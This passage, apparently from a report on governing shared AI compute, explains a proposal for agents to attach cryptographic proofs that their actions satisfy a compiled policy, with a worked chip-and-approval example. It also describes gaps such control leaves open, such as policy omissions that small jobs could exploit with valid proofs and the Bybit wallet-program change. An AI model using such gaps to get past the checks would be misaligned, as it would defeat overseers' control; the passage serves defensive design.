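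### A command that carries a proof

Signatures, logs and sensors all leave the receiver to judge whether a command follows the rules. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, a proposal from June 2026, would instead make an agent attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiver refuses any action whose proof fails. The procedure has four steps:

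1. The organisations write the policy as a precise logical statement.
2. A program called a compiler turns the statement into an equation that holds only if the action complies.
3. The agent, or a program working with it, produces a short cryptographic proof that it has data satisfying the equation.
4. The receiver checks the proof, without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

In the translation into equations, zero means true and any positive number means false. "X equals Y" becomes (X − Y)², which is zero only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if they are all zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. A check that a number lies within a range gives 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.

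Suppose the policy is that a job must run at site 1, and that it must either use at most 200 chips or have three approvals. Let r be 0 for a job of up to 200 chips and 1 for a larger one. The policy becomes:

(site − 1)² + r × (approvals − 3)² = 0

| Site | Chips | Approvals | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1 | 0 + 0 × 4 = 0 | Accept |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | Accept |
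| 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | Refuse |
| 2 | 150 | 1 | 1 + 0 × 4 = 1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 | Refuse |

A receiver could calculate something this simple itself. A proof is worth producing when the check takes a lot of computing or involves secrets. Some proof systems keep the underlying data hidden, so in principle A could prove to B that its confidential training code had passed an agreed test without showing B the code.

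The data behind a proof must include the reasoning as well as the answer. In Gabbay's example, to certify that 2² = 4, the data must also contain the steps 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, with pointers from each step to the one before. A table containing only the correct answer fails the check.

The certificate names the policy and the compiler version, so an auditor can later determine which rule the action satisfied. Gabbay describes the conversion into practical cryptographic schemes as ongoing work, and the amount of computing the proofs require has not yet been measured. His paper supports the idea mathematically but does not yet show that an agent could produce such proofs quickly enough.

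### Who writes the rule

In the last row of the table, all five organisations approved the job but the receiver rejected it, because the policy was mistakenly written to require exactly three approvals instead of at least three. The mathematics is correct, and the proof system would be too, but both enforce the policy as written, including its mistakes.

The organisations would discover that mistake the first time all five signed. An omission that allowed too much could go unnoticed for years. For example, the policy lacks the limit on total chips that an advance permission also needs, and every small job that exploited this gap would have a valid proof.

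The malicious transaction in the Bybit theft sent nothing. It changed the program that controlled the wallet, and the attackers moved the ether afterwards. A policy for the wallet might well have limited the amount that one transaction could send, and a proof that this transaction respected the limit would have been valid. The policy would have stopped the transaction only if somebody had thought to forbid changes to the wallet's program as well.

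Gabbay says a certificate proves that an action satisfies the written policy, but not that the policy is wise, the compiler is free of errors or the proof system is configured properly. He leaves the choice of policy to governance and risk management, since mathematics can't settle it.

Whichever of A to E drafts the policy therefore gains a good deal of power. If A's engineers write it and the other four approve it without being able to read the logic, A has in effect decided what the data centre may do. The others should each list commands that the receiver must accept or refuse, and test the compiled policy against all the lists before signing. These tests can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but a list from E that included a job with five approvals would have exposed the mistake in the table.
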